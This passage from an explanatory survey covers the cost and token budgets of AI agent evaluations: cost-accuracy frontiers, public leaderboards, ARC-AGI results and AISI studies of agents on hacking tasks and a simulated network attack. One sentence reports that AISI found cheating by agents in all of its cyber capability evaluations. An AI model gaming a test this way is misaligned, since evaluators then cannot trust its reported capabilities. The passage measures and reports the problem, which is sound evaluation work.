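| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% (82.3–91.5) | $134.50 |

Warming dominated Reflexion and LATS, and LATS cost 55 times as much as warming. Escalation dominated LDB with GPT-3.5 at less than half its cost. The most accurate agent, LDB with GPT-4, cost 2.6 times as much as warming and scored 0.1 points higher, a difference well within the variation between runs.

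The hull also excludes GPT-4 on its own. No agent in the table dominates it, but using escalation for 24% of the problems and warming for the other 76% would cost the same $1.93 as GPT-4 and solve about 91.2% of them.

Researchers had attributed such agents' high scores to planning, reflection and debugging. The experiment didn't support that explanation, because simply calling GPT-4 again did as well. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that even researchers who don't care about cost should control for it. The result may not extend to harder tasks. HumanEval problems are short and come with tests, which makes retrying unusually effective. Kapoor and colleagues leave open whether elaborate methods help on benchmarks such as SWE-bench.

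The same paper distinguishes the cost of running an agent from the one-time cost of designing it. By default, DSPy, a tool for tuning prompts, put up to eight worked examples into every prompt, which the model had to read each time. Kapoor and colleagues searched for prompts that were both accurate and short. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, this reduced running costs by 53% with GPT-3.5 and 41% with Llama-3-70B, at similar accuracy. The savings covered the cost of the search after about 1,350 tasks. A chart of running costs alone therefore makes heavily tuned agents look too cheap to a buyer with only a few hundred tasks.

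### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* in 2025, Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, which covered programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The attempts cost about $40,000 in total. The group calculated costs from token prices on a single day in September 2025 and drew each frontier as a convex hull that included the zero point.

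The most expensive run was the most accurate, and therefore on the frontier, on only one of the nine benchmarks. On the other eight, a cheaper run did at least as well. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest models, was on it for seven benchmarks, and GPT-5 for four. Claude Opus 4.1, which had the highest token prices, was on it for one of the eight benchmarks on which the group tested it. Testing it on the ninth would have cost an estimated $20,000.

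Paying for more reasoning left scores the same or worse in 21 of 36 comparisons between a lower and a higher effort setting.

The frontier looked different when the group measured cost in tokens instead of dollars. Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier for three of eight benchmarks because it used few tokens, though each was expensive. The dollar frontier also changes when prices change, and the price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80% since its release.

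Scaffolds had a large effect on both cost and accuracy. On Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, GPT-5 with a scaffold called SeeAct cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with one called BrowserUse cost $1,577. Their accuracy differed by two percentage points. The scaffold alone doesn't explain this ninefold cost gap, because the models also differed, and Claude models did better with BrowserUse while OpenAI's did better with SeeAct. Comparing scaffolds on the same models isolates their effect better. In 24 such comparisons with scaffolds built for a particular benchmark, a general-purpose scaffold cost less in 20 but was also less accurate in 20.

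*Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) isolated the scaffold more strictly by using one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2. The test was 400 public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, in which a system has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. When asked for a single answer, the model solved 15.5%. The first scaffold has several copies of the model look for the pattern, then another copy write a program and check it against the example grids. It solved 57.5% at $0.25 a puzzle, with two answers allowed. The second scaffold, which can return to the search for patterns when its program fails, solved 67.25% at $0.62 a puzzle. Each additional puzzle it solved therefore cost about $3.80. The model may have seen some of these public puzzles in training, but that would not easily explain the differences between scaffolds.

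Some of the leaderboard's positions are less certain than they appear in its charts. Most are based on a single run. The SWE-Agent scaffold saved money by caching, but its cost was calculated at the full price for every token. By reading the agents' records, the group also found a flaw in the accuracy measurements. A scaffold supplied with TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, contained examples from the test itself. The group had to discard those runs, which had cost about $1,000.

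Repeated runs are hard to afford. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), a follow-up by one of the leaderboard's authors, the median cost of one run on 50 SWE-bench tasks is $163, and individual agents cost between $0.08 and $32 a task. Ndzomga proposes using only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, which reduces the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and largely preserves the ranking. Drawing a frontier also requires absolute scores, because whether a cheap agent is worth choosing depends on how much less accurate it is. Estimates of those scores became much less reliable when the scaffold changed.

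### Leaderboards that publish cost in 2026

Several public leaderboards now routinely report cost per task. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis combines a range of tests into an Intelligence Index and plots it against cost. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57, about the same as the older GPT-6 Astra, at roughly 15% of the cost per task. Sol's list prices are a fifth of Astra's, so it must also have used fewer tokens or a cheaper mix of them. The most accurate model is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Among cheaper models, Meta's Muse Ember dominates Claude Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort, matching its score for a third of the cost.

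Dollars and tokens still give different frontiers. OpenAI's models occupy most of the dollar frontier, alongside models from Anthropic and Meta. On the frontier for output tokens, the only model not from OpenAI is Claude Fable 5.2. The frontier can also change without any gain in accuracy. On the company's index of coding agents, GPT-6.2 Astra scored the same as its predecessor and GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points below its predecessor, but several of their effort settings reached the frontier because they were cheap.

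ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, has published costs beside scores since at least 2024. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes testing o3 with 6 samples per puzzle and with 1,024. With 6 samples, o3 scored 75.7% on 100 private puzzles for $2,680, or about $27 per puzzle. The 1,024-sample setting used 172 times as much computation.

The foundation's newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports one model's results at six effort settings in two scaffolds. The Standard scaffold is the same for all companies and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

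| Effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

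Within the Standard scaffold, the maximum effort setting was both the most accurate and the cheapest, so it dominates the other five. This is probably because a model that infers how a game works sooner takes fewer turns to finish it. Among all 12 runs, only the maximum and high settings in the Provider Adapter are on the frontier. The scaffold mattered more than the effort setting, since Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard scaffold.

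Comparisons across scaffolds can mislead. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that people widely quoted Astra's 99.9% next to the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different setups. OpenAI had already reported 38.3% for Sol with two settings changed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, said that using different settings for different companies raises a parity problem, but that he accepts it if the company clearly reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result with labels.

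The latest models score close to 100% on these tests. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with the Provider Adapter. On the older ARC-AGI-1, all three models score 98.5%. When models tie on accuracy, they can be compared only on cost, so the cheapest dominates the others.

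ARC Prize's annual competition needs no cost axis because all entries run within the same strict limit on computation. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that the winner a year later scored 91.25%. This design shows which method does best at one budget, but not how any of them would do with ten times as much computation.

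Even a human's position on such a chart depends on what counts as cost. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per ARC-AGI-3 game attempted, before bonuses. It puts the cost at 0.067 cents, about 19,000 times less, when it counts only the energy their brains used, priced as electricity.

### Where a frontier can mislead

The first problem is noise in both cost and accuracy. In the HumanEval experiment, the cost of LDB with GPT-4 ranged from $5.11 to $7.08 over five runs of the same problems. Its averages place this agent on the frontier because of a 0.1-point lead in accuracy. To avoid giving such gaps much weight, Kapoor and colleagues treat an agent as beaten only if another is significantly better.

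Most benchmarks offer much less evidence than five runs on 164 problems. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, usually with one run per agent. If those tasks are a random sample of the work a buyer cares about, the success rate of an agent that solves half of them has a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 14 percentage points. Comparing agents on the same tasks narrows the uncertainty about the difference between them, because a hard set of tasks lowers both scores. Moghe and Chin compared their scaffolds this way, repeatedly drawing 400 puzzles, with repeats allowed, from the original 400. Their second scaffold led by 9.75 points, with an interval from 6.5 to 13.25.

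A frontier shows only the best results, so it tends to include too many lucky runs. Suppose ten agents cost the same and would each solve 50% of tasks in the long run. If an evaluator tests each once on a separate sample of 100 tasks, the top scorer will average about 58%, and only that agent will appear on the frontier. The evaluator can correct for this by rerunning the apparent winners and publishing the new scores. Another option is to resample the tasks many times, as Moghe and Chin did, and report how often each agent is on the frontier.

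Effort settings add to this problem, since a model tested at six settings has six chances of a lucky result instead of one. Comparing two models at "high" also doesn't compare them at equal cost, because the same setting name can mean different amounts of effort. Kapoor and colleagues explain that in the software the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* used, "high" meant 4,096 reasoning tokens for Anthropic's models, while OpenAI did not disclose what it meant for its own.

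A single point can also misrepresent how a model compares with others. If ARC Prize had tested GPT-6 Astra only at low effort in the Standard scaffold, readers would have seen only a score of 17.5% for $38,166. A fair comparison needs each model's whole curve, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* partly provides by joining the results for one model's settings with a line. The leaderboard's notes also limit the chart to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Applied strictly, that rule would remove all 12 Astra runs, and therefore the expensive end of the frontier.

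Costs on a benchmark may also differ from costs in use. NovelQA tests models on questions about novels and asks all the questions about a book at once, so a model reads the book only once. Kapoor and colleagues compared reading the whole book with a system that looks up only the relevant passages. The two were about equally accurate, but the lookup system cost half as much on the benchmark and less than a twentieth as much when users asked their questions one at a time, as they normally would.

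An agent on the frontier may still not be good enough to use. If a buyer needs 90% accuracy and the best agent reaches 70%, mixing agents won't help, because no mixture is more accurate than its best member. Agent B above solves 30 more tasks in a hundred than agent A for an extra $4 a task, or $13.33 for each additional success. B is therefore the better choice if a success is worth more than that and failures do no harm. But if a success is worth $20 and an undetected error costs $100, as it might when an agent books the wrong flight, the buyer would lose an average of $53 a task with A and $21 with B, and should use neither. With these values, an agent that costs $5 a task would have to be right more than 87.5% of the time to be worth running.

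## How much do measured success rates rise with a larger budget?

On some benchmarks, success rates barely rise beyond the budgets that evaluators normally allow, while on hacking tasks they were still rising at 50 million tokens per attempt. The gain from a larger budget depends on the task, the model, the starting budget, and whether the agent finds out that an answer was wrong.

### How to build the curve from logged attempts

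McFadyen and colleagues express the construction of the curve as a formula. Suppose attempt i first reached its final score s_i after κ_i tokens. On a pass-or-fail task, s_i is 1 if any submitted answer was correct and 0 otherwise. The attempt's own curve is a single step:

S_i(t) = s_i if κ_i ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

The success-budget curve is the average of these steps over all N attempts, S(t) = (1/N) × Σ S_i(t). Evaluators usually draw the budget on a logarithmic scale, where 1 million to 10 million tokens covers the same distance as 10 million to 100 million.

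The formula gives an attempt no credit for a partly correct answer that it later improves. If an answer scores 0.5 after 5,000 tokens and a revised version scores 0.6 after 50,000, the attempt counts as zero until it reaches 50,000 tokens. This makes the curve too low at small budgets and exaggerates the benefit of large ones.

*OpenRUA* (2026), which tests language models that control robots, also builds its curves from one set of long attempts. It finds diminishing returns within the budgets it covers. Building curves from long attempts may understate what agents could do with a small budget, because an agent that knows its budget may plan differently, as METR also points out.

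Telling a model its budget may have little effect, at least on short tasks. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open-weight model on repairing 136 short Python programs, with four attempts at each program under every condition. With only a hidden limit of 40,000 tokens, 73.5% of attempts succeeded. A limit of 1,532 tokens, roughly enough for two tries, reduced this to 53.5%. The rate was 57.9% when the model was told about the lower limit and 60.7% when it was given an irrelevant sentence of the same length instead. Knowing the budget therefore didn't help, with a difference of −2.8 points (95% confidence interval −6.2 to +0.7). Larger models that plan over millions of tokens may respond differently.

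### Why a rising curve gives only a lower bound

Suppose an evaluator runs ten attempts with a limit of 10 million tokens. Three succeed, four reach the limit, and three stop earlier without succeeding. The measured success rate is 30%. Statisticians call the four interrupted attempts censored, because the evaluator knows only that they did not succeed within 10 million tokens. Without the limit, anywhere from none to all of those four would have succeeded, so the success rate would have been between 30% and 70%.

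The shape of the curve helps narrow that range. If several successes came just before the token limit, some of the interrupted attempts would probably have succeeded soon afterwards. If the last success came at 1 million tokens, a larger budget seems less likely to help. But a flat curve doesn't prove that the model has reached the limit of its ability, because a cap on turns or time can end attempts long before they run out of tokens.

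### Six models with large budgets

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, published their study in June 2026. They tested three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of OpenAI's GPT-5 (5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. These cover command-line tasks (TerminalBench), problems from real software projects (SWE-Bench Pro), expert-level mathematics (FrontierMath), difficult academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) and medical conversations (HealthBench Hard). Another model marks the medical conversations against doctors' criteria. The study also reused AISI's results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, for a partly different set of models.

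The researchers used one simple scaffold that let a model work for a long time. When the record of an attempt grew beyond 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary, a technique called context compaction. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. To avoid paying for repetition, the scaffold ended an attempt when a separate model judged that at least three answers in a row were equivalent.

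Each model made ten attempts at every task, or nearly 24,000 attempts across the study. In five of the ten, the model was told after each submission whether its answer was correct, and the attempt ended at the first correct answer. (On HealthBench it received a partial score.) In the other five, it was told only that its answer had been saved.

The researchers needed a normal budget against which to measure the gain from a larger one, but 42 of the 61 published sources they examined gave no token limit. For the two software benchmarks, they worked out a typical budget from their own logs by counting the tokens agents had used by the point when the usual time or turn limit would have applied. Where this gave a range, they measured the gain relative to its upper end.

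| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical token budget | Budget tested | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
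| HealthBench Hard | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget, because the increases range from 1.4-fold on TerminalBench to 625-fold on HealthBench. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that both software benchmarks have little room for improvement beyond typical budgets. This fits SWE-Bench Pro, but the gain on TerminalBench is small mainly because the budget increased so little. If the gain continued at the same rate, a tenfold increase in budget would add about 9 points.

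The averages for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are uncertain by more than 10 points either way. The FrontierMath average covers only 12 public problems, and the newer models may have seen some of them in training.

### How this fits with AISI's figure of 25%

In a July 2026 post, AISI reported that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. McFadyen and colleagues found much smaller gains on the same benchmarks, of 1.3 and 0.3 points.

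The results differ mainly because the comparisons start at different budgets. On SWE-Bench Pro the two comparisons don't overlap, since AISI's ends at 10 million tokens and the paper's begins at 16 million. On TerminalBench the paper's comparison begins at 7.3 million, so it leaves out the models' gains between 1 million and 7.3 million. That starting budget is also generous, because it corresponds to the benchmark's longest time limit, 3.3 hours, while the median limit is 15 minutes. Public tests of TerminalBench therefore probably miss more than 1.3 points of improvement.

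The units probably differ too. AISI does not specify whether 25% means percentage points or a relative increase. For Humanity's Last Exam, its post reports a gain of about 22% between 1 million and 5 million tokens, but the gain in the paper was only 12 points over the wider range from 64,000 to 5 million. If both used the same attempts, the post's percentages must be relative increases. A rise from 40% to 50%, for example, is 10 percentage points but a relative increase of 25%.

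### Which curves had levelled off?

McFadyen and colleagues measured how fast each curve was rising when it reached the limit L. If y is the height of the curve in percentage points, the slope over the last doubling of the budget is

g = (y(L) − y(L/2)) / log₁₀(2),

in points per tenfold increase. They treat a curve as having levelled off if g is below 1. Since log₁₀(2) is about 0.3, a curve counts as still rising if it gained at least 0.3 points over the last doubling.

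By this test, the curves were still rising at 10 million tokens for all six models on TerminalBench, and at 50 million for all ten models on AISI's hacking tasks. On HealthBench, all six models had levelled off within the typical budget of 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off earlier, while newer ones generally kept improving. Results on SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam varied between models.

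The threshold for counting a curve as rising is low enough for luck to matter. Each FrontierMath curve comes from 60 attempts, so one late success adds 1.7 points, which is enough. On TerminalBench, with 430 attempts per curve, two late successes are enough. The agreement among all six models on TerminalBench is therefore better evidence than any single model's result.

The reasons why attempts ended help to explain the flat curves. The table covers the attempts with correctness feedback.

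| Benchmark | Solved | Stopped for repeating an answer | Ran out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% |
| FrontierMath | 64.7% | 30.3% | 5.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 49.5% | 46.2% | 4.2% |

Raising the limit alone could have turned only the attempts in the last column into successes, so the success rate could have risen by at most 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 13.2 points on TerminalBench. Most failures on SWE-Bench Pro happened because the model kept giving the same answer, even though the scaffold prompted it to try something substantially different after each submission. The same model might succeed more often with another scaffold. These figures all come from single long attempts, and dividing the tokens among several shorter attempts can give different results.

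AISI explains the differences between benchmarks by arguing that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. Agents can't do this on HealthBench. McFadyen and colleagues mention other possible reasons for HealthBench's flat curve, including gaps in the models' medical knowledge and errors by the model that marks the answers.

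### How much depends on correctness feedback?

Allowing several submissions raised success rates on all five benchmarks, by between 6 points (FrontierMath) and 17 points (Humanity's Last Exam). On Humanity's Last Exam, later submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told that its earlier answers were wrong, and 9.3 points when it wasn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with this feedback and 12.7 without it. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no significant difference to whether a model eventually succeeded.

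Results with feedback are realistic only when the user has a verifier. Someone who asks a model an open scientific question has no answer key, so they cannot get the 25-point gain.

Even the condition without feedback is scored generously, because an attempt counts as successful if any of its answers was correct, including one the model later replaced. When the researchers scored attempts by their first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a correct answer and then moved away from it, so the extra work would have left a user who received only the last answer worse off.

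Repeated submissions also give the marking model more chances to accept a wrong answer. To check this on Humanity's Last Exam, the researchers had two stronger models re-mark a sample. They found one wrongly accepted answer among 2,186 incorrect ones, so marking errors explain very little of the gain.

### What newer models do with a large budget

A newer model might score higher because it solves harder tasks, succeeds more consistently, or needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured these effects separately as reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts, which excludes single lucky successes. Reliability is the share of attempts at those tasks that succeed, and efficiency is the number of output tokens per successful attempt. The table shows the estimated change from the oldest to the newest model on a task of average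 difficulty, converted from their regression results.

| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking tasks | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | −19% |
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +60 points | No clear change |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | No clear change |
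| HealthBench Hard | +10 points | No clear change | −49% |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks and reliability on five, but efficiency improved on only four. The token comparison is somewhat unfair to newer models, because they also solve harder tasks, which may need more tokens. But on the 27 hacking tasks that every model solved, the saving was smaller, at about 60%.

Averages like these don't show declines on individual tasks. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

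A low token budget can hide progress between models. Harder tasks tend to need more tokens, so a tight limit rules out the tasks on which a new model has an advantage. Two models may then have similar scores at 1 million tokens and very different ones at 50 million.

AISI also concludes that newer models get more out of each increase in budget, but the evidence for this is uneven. McFadyen and colleagues calculated how much each model gained per tenfold increase in tokens after it began to solve tasks, then correlated the models' ranking by gain with their ranking by release date. A correlation of 1 would mean that every newer model gained more than every older one. The correlation was 0.94 on the hacking tasks and 0.60 on both TerminalBench and FrontierMath, but between −0.07 and 0.20 on the other three benchmarks.

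*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also reaches more cautious conclusions. It finds that performance levels off beyond some number of tokens in every release period, and that the gain per token shows no consistent trend over time. But it does find that newer models reach higher scores and can use larger budgets before levelling off.

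### Hacking tasks and the logarithmic pattern

AISI's hacking tasks are mostly capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. Finding the text proves that the agent succeeded, so feedback on correctness is less artificial than on an academic exam.

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported a joint study with Irregular. Each organisation ran its own private tasks on models released by the end of November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. All the models benefited from the larger budgets, especially the newer ones. Recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

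AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. In symbols, success at budget B is approximately

S(B) = a + b × log₂(B),

where b is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. The budget has doubled about 4.6 times, so each doubling is worth about 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would require another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million. The pattern must eventually break down, since success cannot exceed 100%.

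Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, found that successful attempts at any one task need fairly similar numbers of tokens, so success on that task climbs within a narrow range of budgets. The average across tasks rises smoothly because that range differs from task to task. If each doubling of the budget brings one more task out of ten within range, the average gains up to 10 points per doubling, although the extra tokens do nothing for the other nine tasks. An evaluator who wants to know whether a larger budget would help with a particular attack should look at that attack's own success curve.

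Jorgensen and colleagues also looked for ways to compare models using fewer tokens. Their full evaluation involved five attempts at each of 107 tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens. A statistical model fitted to 20 attempts, all cut off at 1 million tokens, could distinguish successive generations of models. But short attempts could not reliably predict which new tasks a new model would solve, and those tasks matter most when an evaluator is looking for dangerous capabilities.

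In the study with Irregular, AISI considers its samples large enough to show that success rises with the budget, but too small to measure the rates precisely. AISI also could not separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, and it notes that METR's results suggest the pattern may not hold for all software tasks. Successes also need to be checked for cheating, which AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

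### "The Last Ones"

AISI's "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. It requires an agent to combine, over 32 steps, skills that capture-the-flag exercises test separately. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In its tests, no model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluation with a limit of 10 million would have recorded a success rate of zero for every model.

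AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that, with a limit of 100 million tokens, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. With only ten attempts per model, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 26% to 88% for Mythos Preview and 7% to 65% for GPT-5.5, so these results alone don't establish which model is better.

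In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reports that the model completed the attack once in ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The best two American models completed the attack six and seven times in ten attempts each.

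The ranking of models can change as the token budget grows. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* plots the average number of completed steps against tokens. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. A test with a small budget would have put the two models level, or GLM-5.2 slightly ahead.

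An attempt that used all 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. One Opus attempt costs as much as about 71 DeepSeek attempts, though these would help little if the model got stuck at the same step every time. AISI cannot tell from the curves whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan going.

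The simulation is also easier than many real networks. It has no active defenders, setting off alarms carries no penalty, and its designers built in a route to the database. The 30 million tokens are therefore not an estimate of what an attack on a well-defended company would take.

### How the budget changes estimates of progress

AISI tracks progress in hacking with time horizons like METR's, but requires a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. It timed experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. For each model, it fits a curve of success rate against task length, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve falls to 80%.

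AISI's estimates of models' time horizons rose six- or sevenfold when the token budget increased 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. The estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the most capable models, and from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for another recent model.

Progress also looks faster with a larger budget. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because the newest models gain the most from the larger budget. In February 2026, AISI had estimated from results at 2.5 million tokens that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. If a trend with that doubling time became 60% steeper, horizons would double every 2.9 months and grow about 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold.

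AISI has nevertheless kept the lower limit for its regular tracking. The low limit makes results comparable over time, and without it the best models solve so many tasks that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The published horizons therefore understate what the models can do.

The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because it exceeds the length of AISI's longest task, which takes a person 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI timed few people on them. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with 2.5 million tokens, which is hard to reconcile with a horizon of about 2 hours at that limit. This may be because the curve is fitted to every task, so failures on shorter tasks can lower the estimated horizon. There is good evidence that a larger budget lengthens the horizon, but the exact ratio between the two horizons is uncertain.

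A longer horizon at a higher budget could mean that the model is taking on bigger jobs, or that it is becoming more expensive relative to a person doing the same job. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that analysts should distinguish these explanations, because only the second makes AI less attractive relative to human labour. For AISI's tasks, the costs suggest the first explanation. In the study with Irregular, attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Fourteen hours of work by a software engineer at $120 an hour would cost $1,680. On tasks of that length, a limit of 2.5 million tokens stops the agent long before it costs as much as the person.

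## What is the best way to spend a fixed inference budget?

Anyone with a fixed budget has to choose a model, the length of each attempt, the number of attempts, and a way to select one answer. These choices depend on each other, because a cheaper model or shorter attempts leave money for more attempts. Serial allocation spends the whole budget on one long attempt, like those used for the success-budget curves above. Parallel allocation splits it among several shorter attempts.

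### How long should each attempt be?

Suppose an attempt with a limit of t tokens succeeds at a particular task with probability p(t). Attempts are independent, and a perfect verifier recognises any success. A budget of B tokens pays for B/t attempts, and all of them fail with probability

(1 − p(t))^(B/t) = e^(−B × r(t)), where r(t) = −ln(1 − p(t))/t.

The chance that every attempt fails falls as r(t) rises, so the best length maximises r(t) = −ln(1 − p(t))/t. This expression does not depend on B, so the same length is best for every budget large enough for one attempt of that length, apart from rounding to whole attempts. When p(t) is small, r(t) is close to p(t)/t, the expected number of successes per token.

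AISI's hypothetical model from the previous section succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% of the time at 50 million, so r is 0.0256 per million tokens for a short attempt and 0.0071 for a long one. With 50 million tokens, at least one of 25 short attempts succeeds 1 − 0.95^25 = 72% of the time, compared with 30% for one long attempt. The short attempts would still do better if each succeeded only 1.5% of the time.

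Doubling the length of an attempt is worthwhile only if it raises the success rate from p to more than 1 − (1 − p)², the chance that at least one of two attempts of the original length succeeds. A 5% success rate would have to rise above 9.75%. In AISI's example, each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points, which is enough to justify going from 2 million to 4 million tokens but not from 4 million to 8 million. Attempts of roughly 4 million tokens would then be best. But this calculation treats the average success rate over many tasks as if it were the success rate on each one.

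### Why an average success rate can mislead

Suppose an agent succeeds 10% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half, so its average success rate is 5%. With 20 attempts per task, it would solve 88% of the first half and none of the second, or 44% overall. No number of attempts would raise that above 50%. An agent that succeeded 5% of the time on every task would solve 64% of them with 20 attempts each.

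The same problem can change whether short or long attempts are better. In every row of the table below, a short attempt succeeds 5% of the time on average, and one long attempt at the same total cost solves 30% of tasks.

| Share of tasks that short attempts can solve | Success rate on each of those tasks | Solved by 25 short attempts | Solved by one long attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 72% | 30% |
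| 50% | 10% | 46% | 30% |
| 30% | 16.7% | 30% | 30% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% | 30% |

Short attempts are the better choice only if they can solve more than about 30% of the tasks, and the average of 5% doesn't show whether they can.

Using the average never makes repeated attempts look worse than they are. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, explain that pass@k rises more and more slowly as p increases, so tasks with a high p add less to the total than tasks with a low p take away. They correct for this by describing the spread of p across tasks with a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The average pass@k is then

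1 − Beta(a, b + k)/Beta(a, b),

where Beta is the beta function. With a = 1 and b = 19, the average p is 5% and the formula simplifies to k/(19 + k). Twenty attempts would then solve 51% of tasks.

The error can be large. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examined answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. The model solved a problem 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would have a 96% chance of solving each one at least once in ten attempts. The measured rates for each problem give an average of 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of them. Adding a second model may not help much. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80, so the two models mostly struggled with the same ones.

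Some tasks can only be completed in long attempts. No model completed AISI's simulated network attack, "The Last Ones", with fewer than 30 million tokens, so ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would all have failed.

### One long attempt or ten short ones?

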